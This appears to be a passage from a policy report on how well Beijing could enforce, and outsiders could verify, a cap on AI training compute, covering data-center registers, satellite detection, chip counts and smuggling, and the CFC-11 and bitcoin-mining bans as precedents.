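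Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek are private. The state has plenty of influence over them, but it doesn't have an owner's power to appoint their engineers or see their job queues. Private money may also matter more in future. HK01 reports that an official at the planning agency's information center expects 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in the computing network between 2026 and 2030, mostly from outside government.

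Project approval works on a longer timescale. When the government named Qingyang as a hub in 2021, the city had no large server halls. By the end of 2025 it had over 110,000 PFLOPS, and local plans for 2026 included 22 more buildings, People's Daily reported. Central planners can evidently build up a computing industry in a place they choose. Preventing construction elsewhere is harder because local governments like data centers and have built too many, though the state also has a say over land and electricity. Licensing gives the state further control, since operators of the new interconnection nodes need a telecom license, which the regulator can take away, and a three-year record free of serious breaches of trust.

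The Communist Party has its own hierarchy alongside these formal powers. Ministers, regulators and heads of state companies hold Party posts, and the Party can promote, discipline or remove them. Some of this supervision is routine. 中国电子报 reported, on the same front page as the January monitoring order, that a vice-minister had personally reviewed the Party work of units under the industry ministry, including the research institute whose chief engineer speaks publicly for the computing platform. Other cases are harsher. In July 2022, the Party's discipline commission announced investigations of the industry minister, Xiao Yaqing, and of Ding Wenwu, who ran the main state fund for chipmakers. Neither case concerned a limit on computing, but an official who failed to enforce one would have good reason to fear a Party investigation or removal as well as a fine.

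### Stopping a training run

At the end of 2025, the data administration's scheduling platform monitored 1,129 facilities but could schedule only 110,000 PFLOPS, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). That was 7% of national capacity. Scheduling means sending a job to a machine with room for it. It doesn't imply a power to switch off a data center or end a job that a machine's owner is running for itself.

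More than 20 scheduling operators had joined the system by late August, according to 钛媒体's *全国一体化算力网加快构建，20余家算力调度主体入驻*, so it is growing, but as a market with many dispatchers. Zhang Huawei, who manages the product at China Mobile, told People's Daily that whether the network needs a unified scheduling authority was still an open question.

Beijing could stop a training run today by telephoning the company, sending the police, threatening the company's license or having the grid operator cut the power. These methods are slower than an off switch, but a large training run lasts for weeks, so an order that takes three days to carry out would usually be fast enough. Beijing would find it harder to learn about the run early.

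Some evidence suggests that such orders work. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centers less than 30% complete to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them. Physically removing chips costs more than pausing a job, but the order applied only to state-funded projects, where the government could expect the least resistance. In June 2025, several of the largest AI companies also disabled photo recognition in their chatbots across the country at the same time, to prevent cheating during the national college entrance exam. An official may have ordered this, or the companies may have anticipated what the government wanted.

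China also controls the release of AI models. Companies must complete a filing before they offer generative AI to the public, and 748 services had done so by the end of 2025, according to Global Times. The authorities can keep an unfiled model off the Chinese market. This check comes too late to enforce a limit on training, and it does not cover models that developers keep for internal use.

### Where control gives out

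Chinese regulators often enforce rules through campaigns. The leadership picks a problem, sets a deadline, sends inspectors from outside the area and publicly punishes some officials. Every agency treats the problem as urgent for a few months, and then attention moves elsewhere. Beijing enforced its 2021 ban on bitcoin mining this way. Campaigns work well for clearing out a visible activity by a set date. But a compute limit would need steady attention for years from people who understand job logs, and violators could wait for a campaign to pass.

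China already inspects data centers routinely for energy use. 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026) includes computing facilities above 800 standard racks in the year's energy inspections, and the industry ministry issued a manual for inspecting data centers' efficiency in 2024. At 2.5 kilowatts a rack, the threshold is 2 megawatts, enough for about 1,500 H100s, which would need five years to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. Inspectors therefore already have grounds to enter every site in Shanghai that could finish such a run sooner. They measure electricity use, and would need different training to examine workloads. A compute inspectorate would also run counter to a central instruction, cited in the Shanghai notice, to restrain inspections of companies. The government issued that instruction because businesses complained of too many inspections.

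Local misreporting is a more serious problem, and air pollution shows how it can work. Until about 2013, Chinese cities largely reported their own air quality, and Beijing judged city officials partly on those reports. The government then installed automatic monitors that sent readings straight to the capital. Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared the reported figures just before and just after each monitor was automated. Reported concentrations of PM10, a measure of coarse particles, jumped by 35% and stayed up. The earlier figures must have been too low, because the air had not suddenly become dirtier.

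Automation did not end the cheating. In 2016, environmental officials in the city of Xi'an got into monitoring stations and stuffed cotton gauze into the equipment to filter the air it sampled. A court sent them to prison the next year. By then the environment ministry had taken over the national monitoring stations from local governments, and central inspection teams led by minister-level officials were visiting every province. The first round of inspections, finished in 2017, led to penalties for about 18,000 officials. Beijing got better data only after it had replaced the people who ran the instruments and frightened those who might tamper with them.

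The computing platforms are at roughly the stage of the first automatic pollution monitors. Provincial systems collect the data and pass it upward. Provinces now have reason to overstate their computing capacity, because it attracts subsidies and praise, but under a cap they would have reason to underreport it. A register that looks complete today could therefore start omitting chips just when Beijing needed it to enforce a limit, and its past accuracy would be weak evidence that it was still accurate. Chips are easier to recheck than past air pollution, so a surprise visit can expose a false entry.

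The survey's count may already leave out smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips had reached China in breach of American export rules during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Because the survey asks how many chips owners have and how many are Chinese, owners of smuggled chips have reason to underreport. The survey's ban on leaks may reassure some of them, since they could report the chips without Washington finding out. Beijing has had little reason to look for smuggled chips, because they help Chinese companies. Under a limit on AI compute it would have to start looking, and the middlemen who kept the chips out of American records could keep them out of Chinese records too.

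It is also unclear which agency would be in charge. The internet regulator handles AI services and has intervened on chips, the planning agency and its data administration oversee the hubs, and the industry ministry is responsible for the carriers, the licenses and the larger register. Another network, the National Supercomputing Internet, had connected more than 30 centers, according to 环球网. Its core site in Zhengzhou houses the first cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips, the kind of machine that a limit on training would most need to cover.

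This division makes extra work for everyone. Shanghai's operators, for example, had to register twice in four months. It also lets a company tell each regulator that another one has the details. But the agencies can work together, as they did on the 2025 survey, and the top leadership could put one of them in charge if it cared enough about a limit. Giving an agency authority over the armed forces would be harder, because they answer to the Party's Central Military Commission and not to any ministry. None of the official accounts of the platforms mentions military computing. If the army conducted an undeclared training run, the industry ministry probably could not see it and certainly would have no authority to stop it.

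### What Beijing could impose now

How much of this matters depends on the kind of limit. The table covers each possible kind but leaves out military sites, where civilian agencies could not enforce any of them.

| Part of a limit | Could Beijing impose it today? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Register all large data centers | Yes, mostly by enforcing existing rules | Self-reported entries and slow connection of new sites |
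| Cap the size of new data centers | Yes, through project approval, licenses and power | Local governments that want the investment |
| Cap the number of chips | Partly, since it controls legal imports and can order companies to report their stocks | Smuggled chips and fast-growing domestic production |
| Stop a training run that it has identified | Yes, within days | Finding the run in time |
| Require declaration of all large training runs | It could issue the order at once but would catch only some violators | No general record of what privately owned chips are doing |
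| Cap the total compute used to train one model | Not reliably | Runs split among companies, sites or countries |

Beijing could get partway to the reference agreement (fifth row) with what it already has. At the end of 2025 China had 42 clusters of 10,000 or more AI chips, according to Xinhua. There are surely more now, but still few enough for a ministry to assign an official to each. Anyone attempting a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in much less than a year would have to use the biggest of these clusters or combine several. The official could start with utilization data, because a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy day and night for weeks. Running a popular chatbot can do the same, so the official would also need to see the job records.

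The government would need to require cloud companies, and companies with their own clusters, to keep these records in a standard form and hand them over. It would also need staff who could spot false records. Neither requires new technology. If the leadership were determined, a rule covering the few dozen largest civilian clusters could probably be working within a year or so. Comparable coverage of smaller sites would probably take much longer.

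## What outsiders can establish without China's cooperation

If Beijing imposed a rule on its few dozen largest clusters and did not let inspectors in, Washington would have to check compliance using satellite images, records of chip sales, company documents, Chinese statistics and intelligence. Arms control specialists call a state's own tools for monitoring another from outside, such as satellites and signals intelligence, its national technical means. All these sources together can locate most large data centers that nobody is trying to hide and give a rough total for China's AI chips, but they show very little about what the chips are doing.

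### Reading a data center from above

A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and most of the equipment that removes the heat stands outdoors, where a satellite can photograph it. Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps a public database of large AI data centers based on satellite images, permits, and company statements. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish these buildings from warehouses and factories: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Chinese substations are often indoors, but cables still come out of them.

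Epoch's analysts count the cooling units, measure their fans and estimate how much heat they can remove. From this they estimate the power available to the computing equipment, then divide it by the power each chip needs to get the number of chips. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling capacity, almost exactly what a permit document implied. They think their estimate of the power available to a site's computing equipment is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause bigger errors. When they mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The number of chips is less certain than the power, because the analysts usually have to infer the type of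 chip from what the owner was buying at the time.

The method also works in China. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, held about 81,000 H100-equivalents by August 2026 and had 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Epoch has followed the site since bulldozers began clearing the land in October 2023. It judged one building operational in May 2026 because the structure was complete, cars stood outside, and colored smears in the image showed fans turning. For the next building due to open, it relied partly on a local government notice about a completion filing. Epoch assumes the chips are Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, and that about 76% of the rack space is in use, which is the reported rate for the surrounding district.

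Chinese chips make a site easier to see. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the largest site in the database by compute, needs about 0.85, based on Epoch AI's figures for its power and capacity. A Chinese developer using Huawei chips therefore has to build about two and a half times as much power supply and cooling for the same compute.

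But analysts didn't have to search for Horinger, because it began with an official ceremony. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that images are good for following construction at a known site but poorly suited to identifying data centers from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic. It compares images of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with the owner's press releases. In April 2025 the company announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. Companies have commercial reasons to announce progress early. Under a compute limit, a company planning a violation would have reason to announce nothing, and analysts would lose the announcements that tell them where to look.

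### How small a site can be

In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer tested whether software could recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that his software found every data center in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, and one was a small university cluster.

A perfect score on a small test doesn't rule out a substantial miss rate. If a test included 20 large sites, for example, finding all of them would still be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14%. False alarms also matter when the search covers a whole country. A program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand ordinary buildings would produce a thousand false leads for every million buildings, and someone would have to check each one.

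The cutoff near 10 megawatts makes physical sense because, as Koopmanschap and Barten describe, the cooling equipment changes as a site shrinks. The last column below assumes, as before, that chips run at 40% of their FP16 peak. Training in an eight-bit format could halve the times.

| Compute at the site | Approximate power | Cooling equipment outside | Time to perform 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
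| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 100 MW | Large industrial cooling plant | 29 days |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | 290 days |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, also common on hospitals and supermarkets | 8 years |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 80 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can detect most sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents of computing power if nobody is hiding them. They acknowledge that this number rests on a single open-source analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The threshold corresponds to about 10 megawatts of power. Huawei's chips need more power for the same computing, so 10 megawatts at a Chinese site would correspond to roughly 5,000 H100-equivalents.

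Satellite monitoring would help verify the reference agreement if the threshold for declaring a training run were 10²⁶ FLOP, because a single site small enough to escape notice would need most of a year to reach it. At 10²⁵ FLOP, such a site would need only about a month, so satellites would be a poor safeguard. A developer could also divide a run among several small sites, though coordinating them would slow the work.

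Koopmanschap and Barten say that deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They consider the whole range very uncertain. Clymer's result is therefore better evidence about unauthorized breaches than about state-ordered ones. Photographs from aircraft would show more detail, but China can close its airspace. Electricity records could reveal a large, steady load, but state-owned Chinese grid companies hold them.

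### Counting chips

Outsiders can also try to count China's chips without knowing where they are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts with chipmakers' reported revenue, estimates how many chips of each kind they delivered, and divides these among owners using company filings, analysts' research and press reports. It estimates that there were about 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025, including 1.12 million owned by Chinese companies. Koopmanschap and Barten mistakenly quote these totals as numbers of chips. The difference between chips and H100-equivalents is large for China, since about three Ascend 910Bs equal one H100.

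Epoch has found the buildings for only some of this compute. In late 2025 its database of sites covered about 15% of the world total. Its estimate for December 3, 2026, was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the located sites are in the United States, but several are in China, such as Alibaba's at Zhangbei, which held about 66,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025. We cannot infer from the 46% what share of China's compute outsiders could locate, because Epoch has concentrated on the United States and on the largest projects.

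By the sales count, Chinese companies have just over 5% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The count leaves out smuggled chips and the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. Omitting the smuggled chips leaves a serious gap, since they are inside China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

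Epoch made that estimate in two ways. First, it added up the cases alleged in indictments and press investigations, which totaled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. For this adjustment, Epoch had to guess what fraction of smuggling comes to light, and it considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the estimated sales of each. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000, respectively. The final interval is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, enough for 13 clusters of 100,000.

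China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling through Malaysia but doesn't prove it. The same page summarizes a separate count, based on customs records and Chinese production, in which about 10% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 ended up in China. The sales count puts China's share at about half that, but adding 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would raise it to almost 9%.

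### Why domestic production makes counting harder

Nvidia and AMD are listed American companies that publish audited accounts, so outsiders can estimate their legal sales to China reasonably well. Huawei doesn't publish comparable figures for its AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and infers this largely from the supply of memory. It starts with a press report that Huawei plans to make 750,000 chips with a slower type of memory, then adds the number Huawei could equip with stockpiled foreign memory, smuggled memory and memory made in China. The total matches a Wall Street Journal report, which is some reassurance, but a 20% error would still amount to 176,000 H100-equivalents in a single year.

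Foreign parts in Chinese AI chips have so far made it easier for outsiders to gather evidence without China's cooperation. When analysts took apart Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, they found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Foreign suppliers have records of such parts, and their governments can ask for those records. Epoch expects Huawei to use up its stockpile in 2026, after which Chinese manufacturers will hold more of the evidence.

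Those factories are also taking over the Chinese market. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) expects Chinese products to capture nearly 90% of the country's high-end AI chip market this year. As a result, outsiders have to infer a growing share of the chip supply instead of counting it. However, several of Huawei's smaller competitors are selling shares to the public or plan to, and their prospectuses may disclose how many chips they have shipped.

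### The official total against outside counts

The official total for March 2026 was about 1.88 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. About a million of these are in data centers abroad that Chinese companies rent. The remaining 1.82 million is about 3% below the official total.

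The close match is partly luck, because ChinaTalk's chip count runs to roughly the end of 2025, when the official total was only 1.59 million. The table compares figures for about that date. The rows that add smuggled chips are simple sums of the published medians.

| Count, around the end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Official total | 1.59 |
| Epoch AI, legal imports plus Huawei | 1.12 |
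| Epoch AI, with smuggled chips added | 1.78 |
| ChinaTalk, legal imports plus all Chinese makers | 1.36 |
| ChinaTalk, with smuggled chips added | 1.82 |

ChinaTalk has found about 230,000 more H100-equivalents than Beijing reports if the official total includes smuggled chips, and about 230,000 fewer if it doesn't.

The number format explains little of the gap, provided everyone reads it correctly. Epoch and ChinaTalk define an H100-equivalent by eight-bit speed, while the official figure uses sixteen-bit speed (FP16). Many AI chips, like the H100, run twice as fast at eight bits as at sixteen, so the choice of format usually doesn't change the result. But when a chip has no eight-bit mode, Epoch compares its sixteen-bit speed with the H100's eight-bit speed, so the chip counts for half as much as it does in the official total.

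Misreading the number format is a more serious mistake. Someone who took the 1.88 million PFLOPS to be FP8 would get 940,000 H100-equivalents and might conclude that China had half as many chips. Chinese plans have also used other formats. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives the national goal for 2025 as 300 EFLOPS in FP32, a 32-bit format. The official AI total at the end of that year was 1,590 EFLOPS, about five times the goal, but it was measured in FP16, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

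Older chips can make the official total higher or lower than ChinaTalk's count of imports. ChinaTalk's count starts with Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, so any earlier chips still running in Chinese data centers would raise only the official total. But ChinaTalk also counts chips that have since burned out, which a current register should leave out.

Idle chips affect some comparisons but not others. A chip in a warehouse appears in sales figures but not in a register of working data centers. Once installed, it counts fully in both, however little work it does. An estimate based on how much computing Chinese AI services need would miss idle chips. ChinaTalk also published an estimate of this kind, by a different author, and it too came to roughly 2.8 million. Perhaps few chips are idle, or perhaps errors in the two estimates happened to cancel.

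Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the chips in ChinaTalk's 1.82 million have failed or are still in boxes, and that the official total includes 150,000 H100-equivalents of older chips. After adjusting for both, the outside estimate would be 1.64 million and the official total 1.44 million. The totals alone can't show whether the difference of 200,000 comes from smuggled chips that owners never reported, an overestimate of Huawei's production, or two hidden clusters of 100,000.

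Outside counts make it unlikely that the official total is wrong by a factor of three, and they would make it risky for China to lie about its capacity on a large scale. But a secret cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be only about 6% of the official total for the end of 2025, well within the error of every method here. ChinaTalk claims confidence only within an order of magnitude. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat data on Chinese AI systems as a lower bound, citing limited coverage and the country's opaque computing infrastructure.

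The totals also go out of date quickly. The official figure rose by 54% between December 2025 and July 2026, so an estimate that took half a year to prepare could miss more capacity than China would need for a large violation.

### The Top500 and "dark" compute

In spring 2026, The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, a reprint from the South China Morning Post, reported a much larger discrepancy between the official total and China's entries in the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The official figure of 1,882 exaflops (the same 1.88 million PFLOPS) was more than 6,000 times the list's figure for China.

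The two numbers measure different things, as the article acknowledges. The Top500 ranks machines by their measured speed on a standard problem in 64-bit arithmetic, which is much slower than the formats AI uses. According to the article, the official total would be roughly 120 to 230 exaflops after adjusting for this. That adjustment alone reduces the ratio from 6,000 to between about 400 and 700. The rest of the gap is unsurprising, because the official figure adds up the theoretical peak of AI data centers across the country, while the Top500 includes only machines whose owners chose to enter them.

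The same comparison would make the United States appear to have dark compute too. Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 1,100 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic. El Capitan, the fastest American machine on the November 2025 list, has about 1.8 exaflops in 64-bit arithmetic. One commercial data center would appear to be about 600 times as powerful as the country's best supercomputer. The word "dark" also fits China's total poorly, because China's industry ministry announced it.

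The TOP500 list of supercomputers shows how disclosure can depend on a government's choice. Chinese institutions once entered their machines eagerly, but after 2019 they kept their most advanced systems off the list. Jack Dongarra, one of the list's founders, told the South China Morning Post in 2023 that this had happened amid rising geopolitical tension and American export controls. In November 2025 the fastest Chinese system on the list ran at less than 0.1 exaflops, although Dongarra thought that China probably had much faster ones. China returned to the list in June 2026 with a machine called LineShine. Anyone who had relied on the list to count China's supercomputers would have wrongly concluded that China had paused building them.

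### Records that Beijing can close

Much of the outside evidence comes from documents, such as tenders, that people in China publish for their own reasons. In 2022 researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology searched the Chinese military's public purchase records and identified 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. The records showed which chips some military units wanted, but 97 chips are far too few to support any conclusion about a large cluster.

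The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that American research based on such sources had helped persuade Beijing to restrict foreigners' access to Chinese data. That spring, the academic database CNKI suspended foreign institutions' access to some of its collections, including statistical yearbooks, and the financial data company Wind limited what overseas customers could see. A revised counter-espionage law that took effect in July 2023 extended the definition of spying to cover documents and data related to national security and interests, without precisely defining either. Researchers inside China now take a greater risk if they help a foreigner locate a data center.

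Some information is still public despite these restrictions. Epoch found the notice about Horinger, and the ministries still publish their totals. Beijing may like to advertise its progress, and local governments want investors to see their new data centers. Both motives would weaken under a compute limit, because a high total might invite questions. If China published less, foreign governments would have less evidence to check, but this would not prove that China was cheating, since the restrictions began years before any limit.

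### The work inside

Satellite images can often show whether a data center is running. Analysts look for turning fans and water vapor above cooling towers. Commercial thermal cameras in orbit can now distinguish features about 3.5 meters across, which may be enough to pick out warm roofs and chillers. But heat doesn't show whether the chips are training a model, and Epoch notes that even a perfect analysis of a site may leave it unclear who is using them. Construction gives early warning of a new data center. Horinger's buildings, for example, took about two years to go from shell to operation, but cameras can't detect when a new training run starts in a finished building.

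Developers sometimes disclose the missing information themselves. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the final training of its V3 model had taken 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s, which match the H100 in arithmetic speed. It also reported 14.8 trillion tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of one) and 37 billion parameters in use for each token. A standard rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token:

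6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At their FP16 peak, the chips could have performed about 10²⁵ operations in the reported time. Training would have required about a third of that, which is plausible, so the reported numbers are consistent with each other. Because DeepSeek released the model, outsiders can also confirm its size, but not how much text it trained on. DeepSeek said that its figures left out earlier research and experiments. A company that wanted to hide a run could publish nothing about it.

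The remaining option is intelligence. An intercepted message, a recruited engineer or a stolen job log might reveal a prohibited training run that no satellite could identify, perhaps before the run finished. Nobody outside the agencies knows how likely this is, and if a compute limit depended on it, China could not judge what behavior would reassure Washington. The evidence would also be hard to use. If American officials showed a stolen log to Chinese negotiators, they could expose the source, and Beijing could call the log a forgery. Allied governments might believe the log was real, but they could not check it themselves and would mostly be trusting Washington.

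## Three cases in which state control and outside detection came apart

Outsiders have uncovered hidden violations of other bans. China banned an ozone-depleting gas and later bitcoin mining, but violations of both bans continued. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and then built a huge secret program to make them. No compute limit exists, so cases like these are the best available guide to how outsiders might learn of a violation.

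### A banned gas over eastern China

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used to blow the bubbles in insulating foam. It drifts up to the stratosphere and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, industrialized countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and developing countries, including China, by 2010. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) describes how Beijing carried out its phase-out. The environment ministry set quotas, companies needed a license to make or trade any ozone-depleting substance, and local officials made both regular and unannounced inspections.

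*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018), a study led by researchers at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), compared the official record with air samples from remote stations. Countries had reported almost no CFC-11 production since 2006, so its concentration in the air should have fallen faster each year as old foam had less of the gas left to leak. Instead, the concentration fell by a steady 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, and by only 1.0 a year in 2015–2017.

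The stratosphere might have been destroying less CFC-11, so this slowdown did not prove that anyone was making it. But the gap between concentrations in the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had also widened by 50%, which suggested new emissions in the north, where most industry is. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, high autumn readings of CFC-11 had begun to coincide with high readings of other industrial chemicals, which they had not done before 2012. Wind data linked the polluted air to eastern Asia.

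Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 metric tons a year, or 25 ± 13%. Their more detailed simulations suggested that unusual air circulation might explain up to half of the apparent increase. Leaks from old products were an unlikely explanation, because the share escaping each year would have had to double over 15 years. The team concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

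A year later, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced much of the increase to one region. Two stations, in South Korea and Japan, are close enough to catch plumes of pollution before they disperse, and scientists can use wind data to work out where each plume came from. The increase came mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) gives these emissions, in gigagrams a year:

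| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (world figure may include 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

NOAA estimates the increase between the first two periods at 13 ± 7 for the world and 7 ± 4 for eastern China. The region therefore accounts for about half of the increase, but the uncertainties are so wide that its true share could be much smaller or nearly all of it.

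Air samples could not identify any factories. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, did that by contacting Chinese companies undercover and buying samples online to test. In June 2018, a month after Montzka's article, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP 2018) noted that EIA and the New York Times were pointing to eight factories in China. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018), published in July, gave evidence from 18 companies in ten provinces. Yang reports that, according to EIA, foam makers secretly went back to CFC-11 because stricter building standards and the phase-out of a legal substitute had raised prices. Most were small or medium-sized companies, which made them harder to police.

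At a treaty meeting that month, the Chinese delegation praised the scientific article but denounced the EIA report as "baseless accusations" from unreliable sources on social media. By November it had admitted that its system for monitoring ozone-depleting substances was "extremely weak". Beijing could question how a campaign group had obtained its samples, but it could do little about air measurements taken in Hawaii.

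### The crackdown and what it left unexplained

China's own account, circulated as UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), lists what inspectors found. In July 2018 officials demolished two secret factories. One, behind a seafood-processing workshop in Liaoning, had no production records and held 145 tons of carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11. The other was in an idle machine plant in Henan. Inspectors found a third factory in Henan in May 2019. Between August and October 2018, inspectors visited 1,172 companies and punished six for using CFC-11, with fines totaling 1.4 million yuan. In the summer of 2019 they visited 656 companies and sent samples from 37 for laboratory retesting.

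The ministry also targeted the raw material, carbon tetrachloride, which only 16 companies in the country produced as a by-product. It sent inspectors to all of them in two-week shifts from June 2019, and it ordered the companies to install automatic meters.

*A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Western and colleagues, 2021) reports that the region's CFC-11 emissions fell to 5.0 ± 1.0 gigagrams in 2019, below their level before the breach. NOAA estimates that the region's decline accounted for 60 ± 30% of the worldwide decline. Nobody has located the rest, because too few monitoring stations are near enough to other possible sources. The timing suggests that enforcement helped but may explain only part of the fall, since NOAA dates the drop in Chinese production to 2017–2018 and the first raids came in July 2018.

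The raids don't account for the scale of the breach either. EIA's *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone killer gases* estimates from the emissions that illegal production was 40,000 to 70,000 metric tons a year. The secret factories had about 43 tons of finished CFC-11 on hand. Stock on hand is different from yearly output, but the gap is enormous, and EIA's *Unexpected CFC-11 emissions* concluded three years after the discovery that Chinese enforcement data had not explained it. Outsiders could therefore confirm that the breach had largely ended even though they had not learned who committed most of it.

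The public evidence suggests that the breach was unauthorized. National law banned the gas, the factories hid from Chinese inspectors, and the central government closed them once it knew. China Daily's *Ministry reiterates zero-tolerance toward use of banned ozone-depleting substance* reported that the environment ministry promised zero tolerance in July 2018. Local officials may have known about the breach before the central government did. China had no national network for measuring these gases in the air and began planning one only in 2019, so foreign scientists were monitoring its compliance better than its own government was.

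The problem may have recurred with HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. The Institute for Governance and Sustainable Development (IGSD, 2024) says that the Montreal Protocol's scientific panel found more HFC-23 in the air than countries had reported emitting, and attributed part of the gap to China.

A hidden training run would leave outsiders less evidence than the CFC-11 emissions did. CFC-11 had almost no legal source after 2010, so an unexplained rise in emissions pointed to a breach, whereas a data center's heat doesn't show what its chips are doing. CFC-11 also stays in the atmosphere for more than 50 years, so scientists could still establish in 2018 that emissions had started rising around 2013. Analysts can also check old satellite images, but these would show when a data center was built and very little about what it was used for.

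The breach was also easier for the scientists to detect because it was large. An increase a third as large would have been within the margin of error of their global estimate, just as a secret cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be within the margin of error of outside counts of China's chips.

The raw material offers a more hopeful parallel to AI chips, because inspectors could watch 16 chemical producers much more easily than the many small companies that blow foam, and the most advanced chips also come from a small number of factories. China let some foreign visitors watch the new meters at work in 2019. But Chinese officials ran the system, so the visitors got evidence of enforcement more than a way to verify the result.

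### Bitcoin mining after the ban

The equipment used for Bitcoin mining is more like that used for AI. Miners' computers compete to guess a number that completes the next block of transactions, and the winner earns new bitcoins. The hashrate is their combined speed in guesses per second. Mining chips can only mine, so they can't train AI models. But like AI chips, they fill halls of racks, use a lot of power and need cooling, and miners can put them in ordinary data centers.

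China banned bitcoin mining nationwide in June 2021, citing environmental concerns, according to Blockworks' *China Reemerges as Top Mining Hub a Year After Blanket Ban* (2022). *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reported that China's share of the world's mining had already been falling sharply. After the ban, the global hashrate dropped by up to 40%, according to Verdict. Anyone can estimate this rate from how quickly the network completes blocks, wherever the machines are, so outsiders could tell that a large shutdown had happened.

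It was harder to tell how much mining remained in China. The South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* reports that an index from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance put the country's share of bitcoin mining at zero in July 2021 and at about a fifth by the end of the year. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining new data reveal a surprising resurgence* gives China 21.11% for September 2021 to January 2022, second only to the United States at 37.84%. Cambridge published those figures in May 2022, seven months after its previous update in October. Until then, anyone relying on the index would have thought that mining in China had stopped.

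The index cannot locate machines directly. Most miners join pools, which combine their guesses and share the rewards, and a pool can tell roughly where a machine is from its internet address. Cambridge aggregates this information from a few partner pools, including BTC.com, Poolin and ViaBTC. A miner in Sichuan who connects through a server abroad appears to be abroad. The Cambridge data suggest that Chinese miners did this until they thought it was safe to stop. The index's figure of zero for China was therefore probably wrong. Part of the sudden recovery was probably existing miners becoming visible again, since nobody could easily rebuild a fifth of the world's mining in a few months.

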